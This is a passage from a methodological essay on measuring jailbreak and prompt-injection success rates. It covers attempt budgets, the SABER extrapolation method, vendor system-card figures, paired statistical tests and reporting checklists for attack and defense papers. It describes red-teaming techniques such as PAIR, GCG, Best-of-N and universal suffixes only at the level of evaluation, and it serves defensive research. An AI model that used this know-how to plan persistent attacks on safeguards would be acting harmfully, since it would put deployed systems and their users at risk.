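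|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 68% |

In the Beta example, about 55% of behaviors have less than a 1% chance of success per attempt, and 35% have less than a 0.1% chance. A few easy behaviors account for most of the early successes. After that, the attacker is mainly repeating attempts on the hard ones.

### What developers report

Published figures for prompt injection show the same flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack got past the model's defenses 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with 100. If every attempt had carried the same independent 4.7% chance, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. Extrapolating from the single-attempt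 rate in this way would therefore overestimate the risk from a persistent attacker, although reporting that rate alone would underestimate it.

Developers differ in how much of this curve they publish. VentureBeat compared the safety documents four companies had released by late spring 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model, gave success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on the ART benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer-use tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta used one benchmark without showing how success rose with more attempts.

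Anthropic has since retired ART because its models scored at or near the maximum. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a replacement benchmark at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The attacker's success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. The new benchmark has more varied scenarios, but Anthropic no longer reports a figure for 100 attempts.

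The same card does include tests with 200 attempts per scenario, using an automated attacker called Shade. It lists both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column of the table below adds the number of scenarios that would have had at least one success if every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding. All rows are for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

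| Model and test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

In the last row, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. About one in 13 attempts succeeded in that scenario and none did in the other 13 scenarios, so the average doesn't describe any of them well.

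The large number of attempts can also make the result look more precise than it is. One broken scenario out of 14 gives a Wilson interval of 1% to 31%, and another 200 attempts per scenario would do little to narrow that range for computer-use tasks in general. Results can vary widely with the type of task. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when the model controlled a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200.

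### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Measuring success within 1,000 attempts directly takes many attempts, because the evaluator must make all 1,000 on every behavior for which none succeeds. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose SABER, a method that predicts the success rate within 1,000 attempts from far fewer. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across behaviors. The evaluator makes n attempts on each behavior, counts the successes, and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely.

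Under a Beta distribution, the share of behaviors still unbroken after N attempts is

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, this is close to a constant times N^(−α). The version of SABER that usually worked best avoids having to estimate the constant by starting from the success rate measured at n attempts:

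ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of unbroken behaviors by 10^(−α). With α = 0.2, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by 0.63, from 51% to 32%, as in the Beta example. Success rises faster when α is larger, because fewer behaviors have a p very close to zero. Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, which contradicts their own formula.

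The test of SABER covered 159 HarmBench behaviors and all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts per behavior to establish the true success rates. They then used SABER to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts from only 100 of those attempts per behavior. The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average.

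The baseline put each behavior's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N and averaged the results. It was off by 12.0 points and never predicted too high a rate. A behavior with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated p of zero, so the baseline treats it as unbreakable however many attempts the attacker makes. Three of the 12 combinations were very easy to predict, because the attack broke more than 99% of behaviors within 1,000 attempts. Without those three, the average errors are 2.1 points for SABER and 15.6 for the baseline, so SABER's advantage doesn't depend on them. SABER's largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

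The fitted distributions also explain why rankings can change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's judge, a trained suffix generator called ADV-LLM had a higher success rate on one attempt than the random text changes used in Best-of-N, with fitted means of about 27% and 15%. But α was lower for ADV-LLM, at 0.16 compared with 0.37, and the text changes were ahead by the 15th attempt. Within 1,000 attempts, the text changes broke 93% of behaviors and ADV-LLM broke 75%.

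Evaluators can also invert the formula to estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. Using 200 attempts per behavior, Feng and colleagues estimated the number needed to break 95% of behaviors in three cases. The estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These extrapolations are fairly short, since the largest true number is less than two and a half times the 200 attempts already made.

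For a fixed total number of attempts, it generally pays to cover more behaviors. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 behaviors. In the HarmBench tests, 8,000 attempts gave errors of 2.2 or 2.3 points whether Feng and colleagues spread them over 40, 80 or 159 behaviors. With 800 attempts, ten on each of 80 behaviors did best, at 3.0 points. (The paper labels these totals as 80,000 and 8,000, which doesn't match its own counts.)

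### How far the prediction can go

The prediction depends most on behaviors whose success rates are too low for a small test to measure. After 100 attempts, a behavior with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt usually looks the same as one that can never break. The Beta distribution assumes that every behavior breaks eventually, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase.

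Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of behaviors never breaks. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π, but a small test provides little evidence about π. In their main tests, the Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check in nine of the 12 combinations, and the other three tended to have too many behaviors with success rates near 0% or 100%. Passing this check on 159 behaviors is modest evidence about the hardest ones. Their experiments directly support using 100 attempts to forecast the success rate at 1,000, but a forecast for a million would rest almost entirely on the assumed curve.

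SABER also assumes that attempts are independent and have a constant chance of success. This assumption fits Best-of-N, where attempts don't depend on earlier failures, but not the successive prompts in a PAIR conversation, where each prompt depends on the last. An evaluator can treat each complete PAIR search as one attempt, or measure the success rate at each budget.

The judge also has more chances to produce false positives at these budgets. Feng and colleagues used the same automated judges for the predictions and for measuring the true rates, so their accuracy figures show how well SABER predicts a judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

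The published confidence interval for the prediction is probably also too narrow, because it includes the uncertainty in α but not the uncertainty in ASR@n, which is estimated from a limited sample of behaviors.

### Counting only attacks that work every time

In an appendix, Monteuuis and colleagues extend their strict rule for judge verdicts to repeated attempts, so a behavior counts as broken only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the success rate under this rule is

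E[p^k].

As k grows, this approaches the share of behaviors that break every time. The two rules can give almost opposite results for the same model. If every behavior has a 50% chance of breaking on each attempt, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds on 99.9% of behaviors, but only 0.1% break on all ten.

The strict rule is useful for judging whether a published jailbreak will work for the next person who tries it. It is also relevant when an attacker has only a few attempts or risks detection with each failure. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that ordinary success rates are inflated because they include lucky successes. That is a fair criticism of a claim that a prompt works reliably, but it is no reason to consider a model safer, because an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can ignore the failures.

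A strict success rate also depends on how the search selected its prompts. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts instead of one before the search accepted a prompt, the share of prompts that later passed ten more checks rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. A paper that reports a strict rate should therefore describe the acceptance rules for both the search and the final test.

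### What zero successes show

SABER can't help when no attempt succeeds, because the most likely value of p is then zero for every behavior. An evaluator can still calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. If each of 100 independent trials succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

If the true rate were above 3%, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of this upper limit. The Wilson interval for the same result reaches 3.7%, partly because it is two-sided and allows 2.5% error on each side.

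The 3% is an upper limit on the average success rate of a single attempt if the evaluator tried each of 100 randomly chosen behaviors once, and it applies only to behaviors of that kind. If all 100 attempts were on one behavior, it is an upper limit on p for that behavior alone. With p at that limit, there would be a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts, so the result offers little reassurance against an attacker who can make thousands. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

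In the July card, Anthropic reports a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent with its strongest safeguards turned on. None of the ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios succeeded. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper limit for the share of scenarios with a success within ten attempts would be 2.3%. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would give a limit of 0.23% per attempt, but attempts in the same scenario are likely to succeed or fail together, so the scenario count is a safer basis for claims about new scenarios.

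These calculations also assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. For the 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts that Willison (2026) discusses, the formula would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05%. Willison notes that these failures give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The limit applies only to attempts drawn from the same pool, and no amount of data on those attempts can show how often a new method would work.

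### Does a defense hold?

An evaluator of a defense wants to know the highest success rate that any feasible attack could reach within a given budget. Apart from sampling error, the highest rate among the tested attacks is only a lower bound on that number. Adding behaviors or runs makes the estimate for each tested attack more precise, but it doesn't narrow the gap between those attacks and the best possible one. Ehghaghi and colleagues recount that researchers in 2025 broke twelve published defenses by adapting attacks to each one, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

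Anthropic warns in its cards that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its results for Opus 5 show how much the choice of attacks can matter. The July figure of 2.0% within 15 attempts came from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. In a September 2026 card for two newer models, Anthropic reports 4.8% for Opus 5 on an updated version of the test, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The new attacks may not explain the whole increase, because safety classifiers could pass some requests to an older model in the September test.

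The attacks in this benchmark come from public competitions, and models targeted in a competition tend to do worse on the benchmark because people tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of the September comparison. This makes the comparison of the remaining models fairer, but the published rates are then for models the attackers had not worked on. A determined attacker would study the target, so the omitted results may be closer to what that attacker could achieve.

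Even the Shade coding test is only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trains the attacker on the same 40 scenarios that appear in the test, which gives it an advantage real attackers rarely have. But the training uses earlier Claude models, and the finished attacker runs unchanged against the newest one. A low success rate could mean that the new model is harder to attack, or that its weaknesses differ from its predecessors'.

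Averaging over attacks can hide a weakness, because an attacker will choose the one that works best. The final success rates that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version are an example:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Template attack | Average | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 75% | 83% |

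Safety training made the model slightly easier to break on average across the three attacks, but 15 points harder to break with the strongest one. An attacker who can use any of the three would care about the second result, although the safety-trained model still failed on more than four in five behaviors.

Taking the maximum over attacks brings back some of the bias that makes the best of several training runs misleading. If five unrelated attacks all have a true success rate of 10% and the evaluator tests each on 100 behaviors, the highest observed rate will average about 13%. For a single defense, this error is cautious because it makes the defense look weaker than it is. It becomes a problem when one paper tests its defense with three attacks and another uses 20. The second defense will look worse, partly by chance and partly because it faced a harder test. The evaluator can remove the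 chance part by identifying the strongest attack on half the behaviors and reporting its success rate on the other half.

A real attacker can also switch attacks from one behavior to the next. If two attacks each break 30 of 100 behaviors, with no overlap, the strongest single attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries both breaks 60%. Trying both uses both attacks' budgets, so the evaluator should report the 60% with the combined budget.

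The budget matters because few defenses could survive unlimited effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare this with the work factor in classical security, the amount of computation needed to break a system. They argue that a defender can succeed by making attacks take more resources than realistic adversaries have, even if some attacks would eventually work. Such a claim still depends on which attacks the evaluator tested, since a more efficient method could suddenly reduce the effort needed.

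A study of robustness in reinforcement learning shows one way to combine averages with worst cases. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained simulated robots to cross a shared grid while an attacker slightly altered what each robot observed. With ordinary training, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals under normal conditions, but only 2.5% did under the strongest of 21 attack settings. A first defense raised the worst-case figure to 59.2%. A second stage of training raised it to 77.5%, averaged over three seeds, with a spread of 6 points. The second stage raised the average over all attack settings by only 2.4 points, so reporting only that average would have hidden most of the improvement.

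Ahmed averages over training seeds, because the claim is about a training method, and takes the worst result over attacks, because the attacker can choose which one to use. The same approach would suit papers on trained jailbreak defenses. But Ahmed's spread across seeds is probably smaller than it would be across full training runs, because all three seeds started from the same partly trained network and varied only the final stage.

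## How should an attack or defense paper run and report its tests?

A hypothetical team wants to know whether attack A is stronger than attack B against one open model. Both attacks search separately for each behavior, and the team runs each attack once on the same 100 behaviors. A succeeds on 62 of them and B on 55. This example can show how to plan, run and report a real test.

### Decisions before the first search

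The team should first write down the claim it hopes to make and the behaviors the claim covers. The claim could be about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, such as "A breaks more of these 100 behaviors than B," or about generalized accuracy, such as "A breaks more harmful requests of this kind than B."

The claim should also specify each attack's settings, since for most attacks they change the result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR with each of three standard instruction templates for its attacker model. With three rounds of conversation against the open model Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of 100 behaviors, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. They also tried 36 combinations of settings for an attack that hides the request in an invented code. The best combination succeeded on 81%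 of behaviors and the average one on 16%, so reporting only the best figure would badly misrepresent the attack.

Maple and colleagues ask papers to report the best rate, the mean and the share of behaviors that at least one configuration breaks. The last figure can mislead because three configurations get three times as many tries as one. If PAIR's chances of success follow a Beta distribution across behaviors, with a run-to-run correlation of 0.3 (the value Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for a similar attack), three runs of the best template alone would break about 90% of behaviors. The 88% that at least one configuration broke may therefore come from the extra tries rather than the variety of templates.

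Next, the team should fix the attack budget, the judge and the stopping rule. If the same judge guides a search and ends it, its scores determine which responses a second judge can assess. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend an independent judge for the final results where possible.

The whole experiment needs a stopping rule too. Suppose the team tests for a difference after every 100 behaviors, up to 500, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. If the attacks are equally strong, it will report a difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

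A small pilot can supply the run-to-run correlation r. Suppose the team runs each attack twice on 50 other behaviors, and both attacks succeed about 60% of the time. The second run changes the result on 9 behaviors for A and 10 for B. If D is the share of behaviors that change and m is the success rate, then

r = 1 − D / [2m(1 − m)],

which gives about 0.6 for both attacks. With only 50 behaviors, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, but that is precise enough for planning.

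### How to divide a fixed number of searches

Suppose the team can afford N searches per attack and runs S of them on each behavior, so that it tests N/S behaviors. Putting this number into the variance formula for per-behavior attacks gives

Var(ASR) = [m(1 − m)/N] × [1 − r + rS].

The second bracket grows with S whenever r is above zero, so one search on each of N behaviors gives the most precise estimate for new behaviors. On a fixed list, the search variance is m(1 − m)(1 − r)/N. It depends only on the total number of searches, as long as every behavior gets the same number.

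The table shows both standard errors for attack A with 400 searches, a success rate of 62% and r = 0.6.

| Behaviors × runs | Standard error for new behaviors (points) | Search noise on the tested list (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 200 × 2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 × 4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 50 × 8 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

A team that wants to generalize should therefore add behaviors until it runs out of good ones. It still needs to run some behaviors twice to estimate r, but using 50 of 400 searches for these repeats raises the standard error only from 2.4 to 2.6 points.

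If the claim covers only a fixed list, the team should first run every behavior once. After that, only repeats can reduce the search noise. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar rule for language-model judges. Testing more of a benchmark's items reduces the variance from differences between items, while ordinary call noise depends only on the total number of calls. Repeats help more in that paper than they would for a plain success rate, because its estimates have an additional noise term that shrinks with the square of the number of repeats.

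Studies of human ratings disagree about whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating on each of n documents gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports cases in which as many as 100 responses per item gave more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. The second study examined several metrics, some of which probably benefit from measuring each item accurately. For a simple average like the ASR, the formula implies that spreading a fixed number of attempts over more behaviors never makes the estimate less precise, provided that an attempt on a new behavior takes no more resources than a repeated one.

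Sometimes they do cost extra, because someone has to write each request and check that it is harmful. If a new behavior costs c times as much as one search, the best number of runs per behavior is about

S = √[c(1 − r)/r].

With r = 0.6 and c = 10, that is two or three runs. With c = 1, one run is enough.

### Seeds and records

Every search needs its own random seed. The program can calculate one from the names of the behavior, attack and defense and the repeat number, which makes each search repeatable and independent of the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that no two repeats shared a seed and that at most 2% of the finished prompts were the same in any two sets they compared. Their attacks with no random search gave identical results in every repeat, so the differences elsewhere came from the seeds, not from other instability in the system.

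The team should save one row per search, listing the behavior, attack, defense, repeat, seed, verdict and number of tries before the first success. It should also keep failed calls and missing verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for part of their critique because the available logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyze. Harmful responses may need restricted access, but the team can safely publish a file of ones and zeros, which is all another researcher needs for a paired comparison.

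### Analyzing the results in pairs

The saved rows show how A's 62 successes overlap with B's 55:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 43 | 19 | 62 |
| **A fails** | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Only the 31 behaviors on which the attacks disagree help to show which is stronger. If A alone breaks a share a of n behaviors and B alone breaks a share b, the difference d is a − b, and its standard error is

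√{[a + b − d²]/n}.

The standard error of the 7-point gap is √[(0.31 − 0.0049)/100], or 5.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +18 points. Ignoring the fact that both attacks were tested on the same behaviors would give a wider interval, from about −7 to +21 points.

McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, uses the same 31 behaviors. If the attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin flip. In the exact version of the test, the p-value is the probability that 31 fair flips split at least as unevenly as 19 to 12, which is 0.28.

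Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, 2013) consider the exact version too conservative and recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p = 0.22 here. The conclusion is the same with either version, but in a closer case a team could choose the one that suited it, so it should name the test in advance. The result also doesn't show that the attacks are equally strong, since the data would fit a 15-point advantage for A.

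The overlap between the behaviors each attack breaks can matter as much as the two success rates. If A had broken all 55 of B's behaviors plus seven more, the split would have been 7 to 0, with p = 0.016 and an interval from 2 to 12 points. If the attacks had overlapped as little as possible, the split would have been 45 to 38, with an interval from −11 to +25 points. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only "62% against 55%".

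A paper that repeats its runs should average them for each behavior before comparing two conditions, because repeated attempts at the same behavior may not be independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed used McNemar's test on a safeguard that sends the model several altered copies of each prompt. Over three runs on 100 behaviors, 43 attempts succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it (p = 0.0003). That calculation treats the 300 pairs of attempts as independent, although each behavior appears three times. If the repeats had added no new information, the split would have been equivalent to about 14 to 5, with p = 0.06. The real strength of the evidence is somewhere in between.

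### What would it take to confirm a 7-point gap?

If A's true advantage were 7 points, a test like the imaginary one would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Miller gives the number of behaviors that a paired comparison needs:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the gap to detect, ω² is the variance of the true difference across behaviors, σ² is each attack's average search variance, and K is its number of runs per behavior. With one run per attack, the middle bracket is 0.305 in the example, so detecting a 7-point gap with 80% power takes about 490 behaviors.

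The formula for two separate groups would give about 775. The ratio between the two answers is close to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two attacks' results, 0.37 in this example. Correlations are often higher between language models on ordinary benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 and a maximum of 5.39.

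Repeating the search is more useful when comparing two attacks than when testing one, because pairing removes much of the variation between behaviors and search noise makes up more of what remains. With r = 0.6 for both attacks, the search accounts for 63% of the variance in the paired difference but only 40% of the variance in a single success rate. Wang found that when two language models answer the same questions, noise from a model's random answers usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions.

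| Runs per behavior | Behaviors needed | Searches per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 489 | 489 |
| 2 | 334 | 668 |
| 4 | 257 | 1,028 |
| Unlimited | 180 | Unlimited |

Adding new behaviors still takes fewer runs than repeating tests on the same ones, but benchmark lists are short. HarmBench's 400 text behaviors are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a 7-point advantage on harmful requests in general if each attack is run twice per behavior, but not if it is run once. With JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors, no number of repeats could give that chance. Confirming the narrower claim that A is 7 points stronger on those 100 behaviors would take four runs of each attack per behavior.

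The team should plan its next test around the smallest gap that would matter to readers rather than the observed 7 points, because a gap that attracts attention is often partly luck. To detect a 5-point gap with about the same amount of disagreement, the team would need about 965 behaviors.

### When one run affects every behavior

Now suppose A and B each produced one universal suffix, and the suffixes broke 62 and 55 behaviors. The paired table and the p-value would be the same, but they would apply only to those two suffixes. For a claim about the methods, the sample size is the number of complete optimization runs. If results for suffixes from the same method have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 7-point difference between methods takes about 33 runs per method.

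The same rule applies to trained attackers and trained defenses, which the researchers must train again from the start.

The first few repeats help the most. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the 95% interval for a method's average is about ±2.5s with three runs, ±1.2s with five and ±0.7s with ten. Five runs can be enough to detect a large difference. If all five of one method's suffixes beat all five of another's, an exact permutation test gives p = 0.008.

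### What a paper should report

Nguyen and colleagues list a minimum record for reproducing a jailbreak test, and much of the first list below comes from it.

**For per-behavior attacks:**

- the claim, the identifiers of the behaviors, and the rule for selecting them if the paper uses only part of a set;
- every configuration tried, with its success rate, and the exact settings of the target model;
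- the stopping rule and separate counts of calls to the target, the attacker model and the judge, as well as gradient calculations;
- the success rate at several budgets, and the rate for the unchanged request with the same number of responses;
- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, the treatment of missing verdicts, and whether the same judge guided the search;
- the judge's error rates for each attack and target, from a sample that people have checked (Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100 responses);
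- the number of runs per behavior, the run-to-run correlation and an interval that matches the claim;
- for comparisons, all four counts in the paired table, the difference and its interval;
- a file with the outcome of every search.

**For universal or trained attacks, also:**

- the number of complete optimization or training runs, and what differed between them;
- the success rate of every run, including runs that failed;
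- the rule for choosing a suffix or a saved model, and its success rate on behaviors that played no part in the choice;
- an interval based on the number of runs;
- the computation needed to create the attack, separate from the computation needed to use it.

**For defenses, also:**

- the results for each training seed, or a statement that the claim covers only one finished model;
- results for the undefended model with the same behaviors, attack, budget and judge;
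- the strongest attack against the defense, and whether the attacker adapted it to the defense;
- any overlap between the training data and the test behaviors, including the reply openings that the attacks aim for;
- over-refusal on harmless requests, measured on the complete system.

Runs with and without a defense need the same starting point as well as the same nominal budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed started their attacks on defended models from prompts that the undefended search had already found, then searched further. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a model with a safety reminder in its instructions and 74% of the time with no defense. The extra searching could explain the difference, so the reminder probably didn't help the attacker.

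A defense paper should measure over-refusal on the complete system because safeguards can affect each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated from the false-refusal rates of their seven safeguards that the combined system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. This test takes little compute, since each harmless request needs only one response and no search.

### How to read a paper that gives one number

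Many papers will continue to report a single success rate, but readers can still estimate its uncertainty. They first need the number of behaviors. If the paper doesn't state it, readers may be able to infer it from the percentages. For example, if every rate in a table is a multiple of 2%, the test probably used 50 behaviors.

Wang's rule of thumb, from a large study of language-model benchmarks, is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one score. For a rate of 62% on 100 behaviors, that is 4.9 points, so a gap between two attacks needs to be about 10 points to be significant. The rule assumes a correlation of about 0.5, which may be too high for two attacks that work in different ways. If their successes were unrelated, the gap would need to be about 14 points. A reader can therefore doubt a gap under 10 points and take one above 14 more seriously.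 Between 10 and 14, significance depends on how much the two attacks' successes overlap.

This calculation applies only to per-behavior attacks. Readers should treat a result from a single universal suffix, trained attacker or trained defense as applying only to that suffix or model.

Finally, to check for bias, the reader should look for the number of responses per behavior, the number of configurations the researchers tried and the kind of judge they used.

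### Objections

The most serious objection is that these practices take too much computing power. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that larger test sets would make this research harder for groups with few computing resources. But several of the most useful steps take almost no extra computing or work, including separate seeds, saved outcomes, paired analysis and a correct interval. Small tests on ad hoc subsets also make more work for other researchers, who have to rerun every baseline on the same subset to compare results. Researchers who can't train repeatedly can limit their claim to the one model they trained.

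Beyer and colleagues suggest that new benchmarks include a small, fixed development set for quick experiments and a full set for headline claims. They recognize the risk that papers will use only the small set. They also cite research in which 100 carefully selected questions reliably approximated language models' scores on a test of more than 15,000. It is less clear that this would work for jailbreaks, because a new attack may succeed on different behaviors than the older attacks used to select the subset.

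A second objection is that small studies can find very large effects, and this is true. If a new attack breaks nine of ten behaviors and an older one breaks just one of those nine, McNemar's test gives p = 0.008. But a huge effect on a few behaviors doesn't show how often the attack would work on other kinds of request. Some red-teaming doesn't need statistics. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, testers often only want to prove that a failure can happen, and one convincing example is enough for that. Statistics become necessary when a paper compares rates.

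A third objection is that careful statistics can make results from a weak attack look like strong evidence that a defense works. The guard model was the best single safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. It let through 3% of the genetic search's attacks on 100 behaviors, with a Wilson interval of 1% to 8.5%. But their second attack, which uses an attacker model, got through 19% of the time, only slightly less than the 22% it achieved with no defense.

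Another safeguard, a filter for improbable text, blocked all 100 prompts that carried a universal suffix and none of the 100 prompts from the genetic search. A paper should therefore always report the interval around a defense's success rate next to the name and budget of the attack. If researchers have enough computation for only one more run, the first run of a new attack designed for their defense will usually be more informative than a tenth run of an old one.

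### Shared tools and conference rules

Software can do much of this work. The Python library *evalci* makes paired and clustered comparisons from just a table of scores for each item and model, runs McNemar's test, and corrects for multiple comparisons. Its default sample-size calculation uses the formula for separate groups, which would give about 775 behaviors in the example. A simulation option allows for correlation between the two sets of results.

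The library's demonstration compared nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Jailbreak rankings use far fewer items and sometimes compare more methods. For example, ranking the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* implies 435 pairwise comparisons.

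Fang and colleagues' Jailbreak Foundry software runs attacks with common datasets and judges and saves the configuration, the cost and a record of each sample. Turning a paper into working code took 28 minutes on average. The researchers used fixed seeds or deterministic settings wherever they could, so measuring run-to-run variation requires repeating the attacks with new seeds.

According to Beyer and colleagues, many new attacks still come with custom code because the shared toolkits are inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn. Maintaining a toolkit also brings little academic credit, so researchers can't count on it still working in a few years.

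Beyer and colleagues argued at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that each subfield needs mandatory reproducibility rules and that reviewers should reject papers that ignore them. They note that NeurIPS and ICLR already have general guidelines. Those may not be enough for attack papers, because a paper with one universal suffix and a binomial interval could truthfully answer "yes" when a checklist asks for error bars, even though its authors ran the search only once.
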